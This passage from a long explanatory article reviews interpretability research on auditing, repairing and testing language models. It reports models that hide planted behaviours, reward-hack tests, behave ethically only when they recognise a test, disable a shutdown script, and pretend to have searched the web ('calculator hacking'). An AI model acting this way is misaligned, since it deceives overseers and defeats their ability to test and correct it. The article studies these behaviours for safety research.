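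Noisy tools also drew agents away from questions that would have worked. In one setting, agents could read transcripts and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program whose standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. With Petri, agents found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. But Petri raised successes from 17 to 41 for a model that agreed with users even when the users were wrong. Steering models towards honesty also misled agents, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

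Agents sometimes saw the right evidence but did not think of the right explanation. For the model that put expected test results into its code, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Anyone who already suspected cheating on tests would have seen why this mattered, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Agents also misread black-box evidence from Petri, whose summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but agents took it for sycophancy.

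This last explanation matters most for claims about visibility. A researcher who already knows the fault can show convincingly that a feature list contains it, but someone debugging a real model has to search the list without knowing what the fault is. Adebayo and colleagues' concept scores had a similar weakness, since they revealed the hospital tag only when someone thought to supply tags as a concept.

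The size of the gap probably depends on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help, and much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are now available. The people who used sparse autoencoders in the 2025 game also recognised the relevant features quickly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) describes a method that could make the search for prompts less necessary. The researchers give a model a little extra training on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviours even when they didn't know the triggers. They haven't yet compared the method with other auditing methods.

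### A brain scan for AI models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, regards auditing games as an early step towards a more ambitious goal. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argued that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. Developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms can't reliably predict harmful behaviour and struggle to rule it out. Conversation is a poor test for deception in particular, because the tester can't trust a deceptive model's answers.

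Amodei wanted researchers to develop an equivalent of the MRI scan, a check-up very likely to find a wide range of problems. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem through training and then scan again. He mentioned the 2025 game as practice, noting that some of the successful teams had used interpretability productively. Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei said he would bet strongly on a dependable scan within five to ten years.

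The AuditBench results fall short of that. In the group where white-box tools helped most, an agent using them still missed more than half of the planted behaviours on average. This shows that finding relevant features in a model isn't the same as having a reliable test, though it doesn't refute a forecast about later tools.

A month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field had taken the wrong approach. They compared AI models with other complex systems, noting that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to work with will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

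That argument is stronger against ruling out faults than against diagnosing them. An explanation of one error doesn't have to compress the whole model. One sentence about the number 42 is enough to diagnose the loan classifier's error, though it describes almost nothing about the rest of the network. But a developer who wants to show that a fault will never occur can't ignore the unusual cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also pointed to a poor record. In one project, researchers noticed a clear pattern in the sentences that strongly activated a unit in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from such research "roughly nonexistent".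 That was too sweeping even in 2025, since two teams had by then used features to find a hidden objective.

They recommend studying patterns of activation across many units, which can represent a broad trait such as honesty, and strengthening or weakening those patterns directly. Karvonen and Marks's edit for race and gender works in much this way. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether researchers should try to reconstruct a model's mechanisms piece by piece, rather than whether they should use activations.

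### Google DeepMind loses confidence in sparse autoencoders

Some of the best evidence on that question came from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 they reported on a practical test, which was to recognise harmful intent in a user's request, even when the user had added a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's restrictions). They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a classifier based on a few clear features to cope better with the new jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental cues.

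They found the reverse. An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

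Sparse autoencoders did help the researchers debug the data, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The researchers removed these differences before making the comparison. But they may not have needed autoencoders for this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when looking for spurious signals and poor-quality data.

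Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders find the right features. They created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, yet accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well from the wrong features, as with the merged feature for job changes and debts.

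In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the good and bad results by arguing that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, but are powerful for discovering unknown ones. This fits Google DeepMind's test, where the researchers knew they were looking for harmful intent, and the 2025 auditing game, where the teams didn't know the objective. It fits AuditBench less well, because the agents there were also searching for something unknown, but sparse autoencoders seldom helped them. An investigator still has to recognise which of the discovered features matter.

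### A turn towards measurable tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a wider change of direction. It had been trying to reverse-engineer the mechanisms of networks as completely as possible, but was disappointed with the progress it and others had made. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, which involved large models reasoning at length and acting over many steps. The team would instead choose tasks with measurable results and try the simplest methods first. It suggested, for example, predicting which changes to a prompt would stop an unwanted behaviour, a task much like Zeller's test of a diagnosis.

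*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the new approach, begins its case studies with the team's favourite example, which is work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Anthropic, a competitor. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. It might therefore act differently with real users.

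Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction in a model's activations associated with recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. This only partly suppressed the recognition, but misaligned behaviour that ordinary testing had missed appeared in about 8% of cases. The Google DeepMind team noted that sparse autoencoders hadn't done better than this fairly simple use of activations, and it couldn't think of another method that it expected to do better.

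One important weakness of this result is that the direction may have contained more than the recognition of tests. If subtracting it also pushed the model towards bad behaviour, then the intervention itself caused some of the 8%. The team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. One way would be to subtract other directions of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

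Even if the 8% is accurate, it doesn't explain why the model misbehaved in those cases, so it isn't a diagnosis. It is still valuable because it kept Anthropic from treating the 0% as evidence that the behaviour was absent. The example also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott at least as well as it supports Amodei, since steering along one broad direction is the kind of method Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend and doesn't require tracing a mechanism.

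In another example, the team diagnosed a model's behaviour in one test without using its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer that would shut it down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to give the shutdown priority, the model always complied. Reasoning text isn't always a reliable guide, though, as Google's accidental penalty showed.

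### Replies to Google DeepMind

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to this change of direction, defends the attempt to understand networks fully. It compares studying a model from outside with debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each experiment gives a little information, and together they may give a misleading picture. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. The paper also argues that a repair nobody understands may stop working without warning.

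The main evidence in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is that circuits are getting simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how a model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. A newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. However, these simpler circuits come from new models designed and trained to have few connections. A company with a faulty chatbot needs to debug the network it already has, and the method is expected to extend to such networks but has not yet been shown to do so. The paper also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures of understanding.

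A critic responded that complete answers about a model are probably unattainable, because being sure why it made one error would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines the explanation. The critic had once hoped for explanations that were much more robust than those from simpler methods, even if they fell short of proof, but had become less optimistic because of self-repair after an ablation. Experiments by McGrath and colleagues support that concern.

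Other replies concern the measurable tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the new approach but warns that the harder researchers work to improve a score, the less it may reflect the goal behind it. AuditBench illustrates the risk. A team that tested its tools only on the document-trained models would have chosen text continuation and expected it to find more than 80% of hidden behaviours, but it found about 31% in the other models.

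*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability by such scores will crowd out work on understanding models. It cites natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, as a method that fails by both standards. People can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be made up.

Their developers acknowledge some of this in the Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes research by Anthropic. They report that the descriptions can make plainly false claims about the model's input. For a text about a royal dynasty, for example, a description might mention a king who isn't in the text. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers use the method to look for signs that a model has recognised a test but not mentioned it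 in its output. They can check claims about a text against the text itself, but they have no independent record of whether the model recognised the test. Steering at least lets them see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them with brief extra training on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, whereas a natural fault may arise gradually from many sources. In the 2025 game, the training data also explicitly described the reward models' biases, which helped the teams that searched it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that the data behind a real fault may contain no such description. OpenAI's records, for instance, would not have included a document explaining that a reward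 favoured goblins.

Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural faults, because the researchers made the models less likely to disclose them. Many natural faults are not hidden. The goblins, for example, appeared in ordinary answers. Anthropic's conversational agent has found both planted behaviours and natural ones, such as a tendency in Claude 4 for conversations to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss".

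The base model in AuditBench may have had faults of its own. If an agent found one, the benchmark counted it as a wrong guess, even though a developer might have wanted to know about it. In that respect, the success rates understate how useful the agents were. But the benchmark did not penalise wrong guesses as long as one of the ten was right, whereas a developer would have to investigate all ten.

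The agents also knew that every model had something to find, whereas an auditor of a real model doesn't know whether it has a fault. Anthropic built this uncertainty into a later blind test of its pre-release audit. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, examined three models trained to sabotage work inside the company and two harmless ones, and had to predict which were which. The harmless models made it possible to count false alarms as well as missed faults.

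## Experiments that try to repair an error from the inside

After someone finds a fault in an audit, a developer still has to remove it without breaking anything else. Retraining may change every weight, so researchers have tried editing only a few weights or adjusting the activations as the model runs. They often start by working out where in the network the error arises, assuming that this is also the place to intervene.

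### Locating a fact and editing it

Early experiments dealt with single facts. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", to which it gives a probability of 0.923. A method called causal tracing estimates which layers store this fact. It adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" in the input, which cuts the probability to 0.001. It then copies the original activations back into a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

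tracing effect = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

If restoring the layers around layer 16 raised the probability to 0.6, the tracing effect there would be about 0.65.

The editing method ROME changes the weights in one layer's block of units so that the model gives a new answer. By default it edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a choice based on tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J had right and tried to replace each with a false one.

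Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that people usually edit, but editing those layers still worked. ROME achieved on average 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Edits at layer 6 were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

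Nearly every edit outside the last layer worked, so tracing had little variation in success to explain. The result also doesn't show that tracing had located the facts wrongly. Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit can outweigh a stored fact without changing it. If layer 16 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" will still put "Paris" ahead. When Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, the tracing results did relate to success. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

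### Side effects on other facts

GPT-J and ROME are old, and later research has paid more attention to what else an edit changes. Suppose a developer edits a model to reflect a company's change of chief executive. The model should now give the new chief executive's nationality when asked, but its answer about where the company has its headquarters should stay the same.

Older methods did poorly at updating related facts that should change along with the edited one. The RippleEdits benchmark tested this with about 5,000 edits. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that methods that edit weights updated these facts less than half the time. Methods that supplied the new fact in the prompt did better.

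Edits can also damage things that ought to stay the same. Barez and colleagues report that ROME and a related method substantially harmed models' general abilities, and that newer methods such as AlphaEdit have largely reduced the damage. Some disturbance remains, though. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to predict which facts an edit would disturb, including facts with no apparent connection to the edited one. In their illustration, an edit about politics alters an answer about music. For each pair of facts they took the model's activations at one middle layer, a and b, and computed

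similarity = (a·b) / (length of a × length of b)

The similarity between the two patterns is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Baser and colleagues then edited one fact in each pair and measured how far the model's scores for the other shifted, using five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, on three models. The rank correlation between similarity and disturbance, which would be 1 if both put the pairs in the same order, ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. For an older, slower method that compared slopes of the loss, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.69.

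Looking inside the model is useful here because a developer can compute the similarities before making an edit and use them to choose regression tests for the facts most at risk. But the researchers selected pairs that covered a broad range of disturbances, which probably makes the correlation higher than it would be for random pairs. They also measured shifts in scores, many of which may be too small to change an answer.

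Removing knowledge has similar side effects. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget a dangerous subject, such as parts of biology that could help someone make a weapon. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods of doing this with about 353,000 questions on topics at different distances from the target. All eight also lowered accuracy on neighbouring topics, most of all on those closest to the target. For example, removing virology might make a model worse at answering questions about allergies. The pattern for each method was nearly the same in four models, so a developer could learn roughly what damage to expect by trying the method on another model first.

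### Four repairs on 400 clinical cases

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to repair language models' medical errors instead of isolated facts. They gave the models 400 patient messages and notes and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Doctors had judged 144 of these hazardous and 256 harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%.

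The researchers also trained a probe on Qwen's activations to separate the hazardous cases from the harmless ones. It reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2%, meaning that a randomly chosen hazardous case had a 98.2% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%.

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that it fails to act on, and put the gap at 53 percentage points. That figure is a ranking score minus a detection rate, and the two measure different things. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe was right in 96% of cases, and the model's answers were right in 70%.

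Even that gap depends on how the researchers scored the answers. They searched for phrases such as "call your doctor", so they could miss an answer that advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39.

The way the researchers assembled the cases may also have raised the probe's AUROC. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could detect only whether the doctor had written a case would rank about 67% of the hazardous–harmless pairs correctly. Another 30% would be ties, because both cases came from the same source, and each tie counts as half. The probe's AUROC would therefore be about 83% without using any medical information.

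The paper doesn't control for this, for example by scoring each source separately. But 98.2% is too high for the source to be the whole explanation. The doctor wrote both cases in about 24% of the pairs. Even if all the probe's ranking mistakes were in those pairs, it would still have ranked about 92% of those pairs correctly.

The source may not be the only easy cue. The probe already scored 96% at the earliest layer, where the model has done very little processing, so much of the signal may come from the vocabulary. A classifier trained on the text alone would have helped test this, but the paper doesn't include one. The probe also learnt from labelled examples of this exact task, which the model never received. The activations clearly contain information that separates the cases, but this doesn't show that the model knows which patients are in danger.

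Basu and colleagues then tested four ways to correct the missed hazards. One set hazard-related concepts by hand in Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model with 33,732 concepts. Another raised 20 hazard-related features in a sparse autoencoder for Qwen. The other two worked at layers 22 and 23 of Qwen. Each took the average activations for hazards Qwen had detected, subtracted the average for hazards it had missed, and added a multiple of the difference while the model answered. The table shows the best result the researchers highlight for each method, with a random comparison for the concept method.

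| Model and repair | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference added at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference added at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The concept repair did more harm than good, and changing random concepts had much the same effect. Setting the hazard concepts to zero worked best, which is odd because one would expect raising them to help. Those concepts had almost the same strength in detected and missed hazards, so changing them probably just disturbed the model.

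The autoencoder had no effect, but this was a poor test of autoencoders. Basu and colleagues trained it only on the 400 cases, which gave about 63,000 tokens for 16,384 features, fewer than four tokens per feature. It also wasn't very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active for each token. Nearly a quarter of the features were associated with hazards. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. It's also possible that the edit never took effect, because replacing activations with an imperfect reconstruction normally changes at least some answers.

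Adding the difference helped more than it hurt, but only at high strength. At a strength of 1, the gains and losses cancelled out at both layers. A random direction with a strength of 5 corrected 3 hazards and lost 9, so the direction seems to matter. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could make the same comparison at 10, the strength that gave the best result.

Even those gains may be overstated. The researchers used the same hazards to calculate the difference and to test it. They also didn't report how many harmless cases the steering turned into false alarms. A model that told everyone to call an ambulance would correct all 79 missed hazards without missing any new ones. The researchers also kept the original list of phrases, so an answer could count as corrected if only its wording had changed.

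The study shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a repair, but it is weak evidence that such repairs can't work. Karvonen and Marks's edit to reduce bias worked much better, perhaps because stopping something from influencing a decision is easier than making a model use information it neglects. Basu and colleagues also suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the probe to flag cases for a person to check. That seems promising if the probe works on cases from a single source.

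### A web agent that invents buttons

A repair can work fairly well even when nobody fully understands the error. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied the same Qwen model as a web agent, a program that carries out tasks on websites. At each step the agent received a list of the actions available on the page and an instruction to choose one, but in 32.6% of 2,071 steps it invented an action. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type in a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

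The invented actions often involved words such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find". The agent seemed to settle on a general plan and then name whatever button the plan required. A probe could partly predict these inventions before the agent had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Probes at later points did better.

Aghzal and colleagues turned one of these later probes into a repair. They took a direction v from its weights, with a length of 1 and pointing towards valid actions, and changed the model's activations at layer 17:

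new activations = old activations + αv

With the strength α set to 20, this fixed 76% of the invented actions and broke 3% of the valid ones. At 40 it fixed 85% and broke 7%. At 80 it fixed none and broke 97%. At the best setting, 40, an agent that took 1,000 actions would go from 326 invented ones to about 95, of which 48 would be errors left unfixed and 47 would be new.

A "fix" here means only that the new action is on the list, and that action may still be useless for the task. The researchers tried 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, so the best one may do worse on new websites.

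Attempts to fix the error through particular components did much worse, and no single component seemed to be responsible for it. The best attempt tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved that of the blocks of units in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Amplifying a single block could make the agent produce invalid actions, but these were often gibberish, unlike its usual plausible inventions.

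The cause in the input was just as hard to identify. Damaging the list of actions affected the agent's choice far more than damaging the task description, but this doesn't show what about a list leads the agent to ignore it. Damaging the list made little difference in about half of the valid steps, because the agent had used the same item before and could recover it from its history. The researchers also removed the action the agent had correctly chosen to see whether it would invent one, but it did so only 38% of the time.

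This gap in the diagnosis mattered when the researchers changed the list of actions from the JSON data format to a numbered list. The same steering then fixed 58% of the invented actions instead of 85%, and still broke 7% of the valid ones. The direction evidently depended partly on the format. Barez and colleagues report that steering often weakens, without raising an error, on inputs unlike those used to derive it. A company that reformats its prompts could therefore lose much of its repair without noticing.

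This particular fault has a much simpler safeguard. The software already has the list, so it can reject any action that isn't on it and prompt the agent to choose again. This would catch every invented action in any format, although the agent might still pick a poor replacement.

### Narrow training with broad effects

OpenAI researchers have used autoencoder features to study emergent misalignment, a fault whose origin they knew. A little extra training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or incorrect advice in one field, such as health or law. A version trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

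To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues compared the activations of 2.1 million features before and after the extra training. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misbehaviour. The strongest responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the altered versions. They suggest that the original model had already learnt to imitate such characters, and that training on bad advice strengthens the imitation, including the characters' other habits, because a bad character is likely to give bad advice.

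The feature's activity also increased substantially when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the researchers' test still showed 0% misbehaviour. Misbehaviour appeared only once the share of bad examples reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. A developer who watched this feature could have inspected the training data before anything went visibly wrong.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it readily, and could compare the model before and after a brief, narrow change. Those conditions seldom hold for a fault that develops during ordinary training.

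### Estimating which features caused an answer

Another weakness of comparing two models is that the features that change most may not cause the behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method OpenAI developed to deal with both problems. ("Latent" means a feature of this kind.) The method needs only the faulty model and some prompts to which that model responds sometimes well and sometimes badly.

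For one prompt, the researchers collect a bad answer and a good one. They then want to know how much less likely the bad answer would become if a given feature dropped to its average level. The loss L is higher when an answer is less likely, so the exact measure is

change in loss = L(feature at its average) − L(feature as it was)

This would take a separate run of the model for each of about 2 million features. Calculus provides a shortcut. One backward calculation gives g, the slope of the loss with respect to every activation at once. If d is the feature's direction, a is the activations at one token of the prompt and ā is the average activations over many prompts, then

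change in loss ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

The factor g·d measures how strongly the feature affects the answer, and (a − ā)·d measures how far the feature is above its average. If the feature is 4 above average and its slope, g·d, is −0.2 for the bad answer, its attribution is −(−0.2) × 4 = 0.8, so it made the bad answer more likely. If its slope for the good answer is 0.1, its attribution for that answer is −0.1 × 4 = −0.4. The difference, 1.2, estimates how much the feature shifted the model towards the bad answer over the good one. A feature at its average level has an attribution of zero even if it could have had a large effect.

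The researchers average these differences over the prompt's tokens and many pairs of answers, then keep the 100 features with the highest averages. They steer the model with each one and have GPT-5 grade the results. This step matters because the shortcut assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between a and ā. If a feature is so strong that small changes to it make no difference, the slope will be close to zero, even though removing the feature completely might change the answer.

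They tried the method on two faults. The first was emergent misalignment in a model trained on inaccurate health information, for which they used 35 pairs of answers. In the second, a model sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, much like GPT-4o's sycophancy, and they used 148 pairs. For both faults, they compared the method's top 100 features with the 100 whose activity differed most between the faulty model and a sound one. More of the method's features could steer the behaviour up or down, and their average effect was larger.

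Of all the features tested, the same one increased both faults the most. Adding it to previously sound models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The feature was most active on emotionally charged political writing, and the words most closely associated with it included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". The researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

Surprisingly, one feature could contribute to both malicious answers and excessive agreement. If it does so in other models, developers could watch for it. But the steering experiments leave some doubt about its role, because pushing a model towards extreme language might cause bad answers that normally have another cause. Subtracting features from the faulty models is a better test. For many of the top 100 features, it reduced both faults. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report whether it also made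 good answers worse, which a developer would need to know before using it as a repair.

The method also doesn't identify which training caused the fault. In the first case, the researchers already knew that the inaccurate health information was to blame. Someone who didn't know this would learn from the feature only that the model had become provocative.

### Repair by retraining on good examples

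The most effective repair for emergent misalignment was further training, which did not use features. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it briefly on secure code. After about 120 examples, misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

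The retraining didn't fully restore the model to its original state. In a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some kinds were still above their original level at the end of the longer training run. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to have suppressed the spread of the fault more than the fault itself. A developer who checked only for malicious answers would have missed the remaining fault.

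Wang and colleagues caution that the result applies only to this type of misalignment. The fault came from brief training, which may be why brief training could reverse it. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models had spread through several rounds of training and into the examples for the next model, so a few hundred good answers seem less likely to remove it.

### Judging interpretability by what it lets people do

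If ordinary retraining works this well, a researcher who offers a repair based on a model's workings should show that it adds something beyond retraining. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the field to adopt that standard. They call research actionable if its findings change the decisions people make in pursuit of some goal outside interpretability. They would judge the research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action helps.

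Repairs should be compared with prompting and fine-tuning (brief extra training) as well as with other interpretability methods. They should also leave unrelated abilities intact and keep working when the model or the wording changes. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models' outputs better than interpretability methods did. The web-agent steering specifies its action precisely, but it lost much of its effect when the format changed, and nobody compared it with a simple check against the list. The toxic persona feature works better as a warning than as a repair, because it reacted to bad training data that the behavioural test missed.

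Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add that a claim to have debugged a model must be falsifiable. Such a claim needs a part of the model that stays the same across contexts, interventions with predictable effects, and an agreed measure of success. They find that many features fall short, because changing one feature may affect several behaviours, or may work on one input but not on a similar one. One success they cite is a concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays, which became significantly more accurate when experts corrected its intermediate concepts. However, experts had to define those concepts in advance, and concepts for knees are of little use elsewhere.

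Some researchers object that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. One of Orgad and colleagues' examples supports this objection. Research on attention heads that continue repeated sequences began as an attempt to understand existing models, and later influenced the design of a new type of network called Mamba. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value and say it needn't produce immediate benefits. Their standard makes most sense for papers that claim to offer a repair, since a repair is meant to have a practical result.

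Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that many studies assume it does, and that this assumption is "largely untested". They still expect research on models' workings to be indispensable in the near term, because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss, but they recommend using it alongside other safeguards. To test the assumption directly, researchers would give two groups of developers the same faulty models, let only one group look inside, and count the errors each group removed and caused. Researchers have made comparisons of this kind for finding planted behaviours, but not in any of these repair studies.

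## What testing and proof can rule out

Ruling out an error takes more than diagnosing or repairing it, because it means showing that the error won't occur for any input in a given range. For example, the lender claims that its classifier approves everyone with at least 24 months in the job, no debts and enough income. That claim is false if the classifier refuses even one such applicant, for any reason. Correcting the old records removes one cause of these refusals, but the retrained classifier could still refuse some of the same people for a reason nobody has noticed, so the lender also has to rule out causes it hasn't thought of.

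### What clean tests establish

The lender could start by testing the classifier on 30,000 applications from this range. Say it approves them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 30,000 passes in a row is (1 − p)^30,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 1 in 10,000. The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

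upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of clean tests

A limit of one failure in 10,000 uses would satisfy most lenders, but it would still allow 100,000 failures from a chatbot that gives a billion answers. The developers would need three billion tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in a billion.

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they represent real use, and that somebody notices every failure. Without the last assumption, the upper limit on the failure rate can be much higher. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI audited about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's replies to real users for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The rule would give a limit of about 1 in 230,000. But the researchers assumed only that their automated audit would catch a behaviour that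 occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, which raised the limit to 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000.

A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. In a billion replies, it could appear 28,600 times. There is little evidence that the audit is this sensitive, and it rests mainly on one fairly common behaviour that the audit would have caught in an earlier model.

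### When the mix of inputs changes

A limit from testing applies only to the mix of inputs in the sample. Suppose the classifier wrongly refuses everyone who is self-employed, and they make up 1 in 50,000 applications. There is about a 55% chance that 30,000 tests include none of them. If the lender then advertises to self-employed people and they become 1 in 20 applicants, the failure rate rises to 5%, which is 500 times the limit, even though the limit was calculated correctly and the model's weights haven't changed. Underspecification also means that two models that passed the same tests may behave differently on the new applicants.

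Developers can keep their tests close to real use by replaying real conversations. Williams and colleagues cut off old conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. This also made the tests harder for a model to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rates for replayed conversations were much closer to the rate for real ones.

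The researchers' forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave were mostly within a factor of two to five, but one was far too low. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser to do sums but acts as if it had searched the web. They predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded. Changes in what users asked accounted for much less. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

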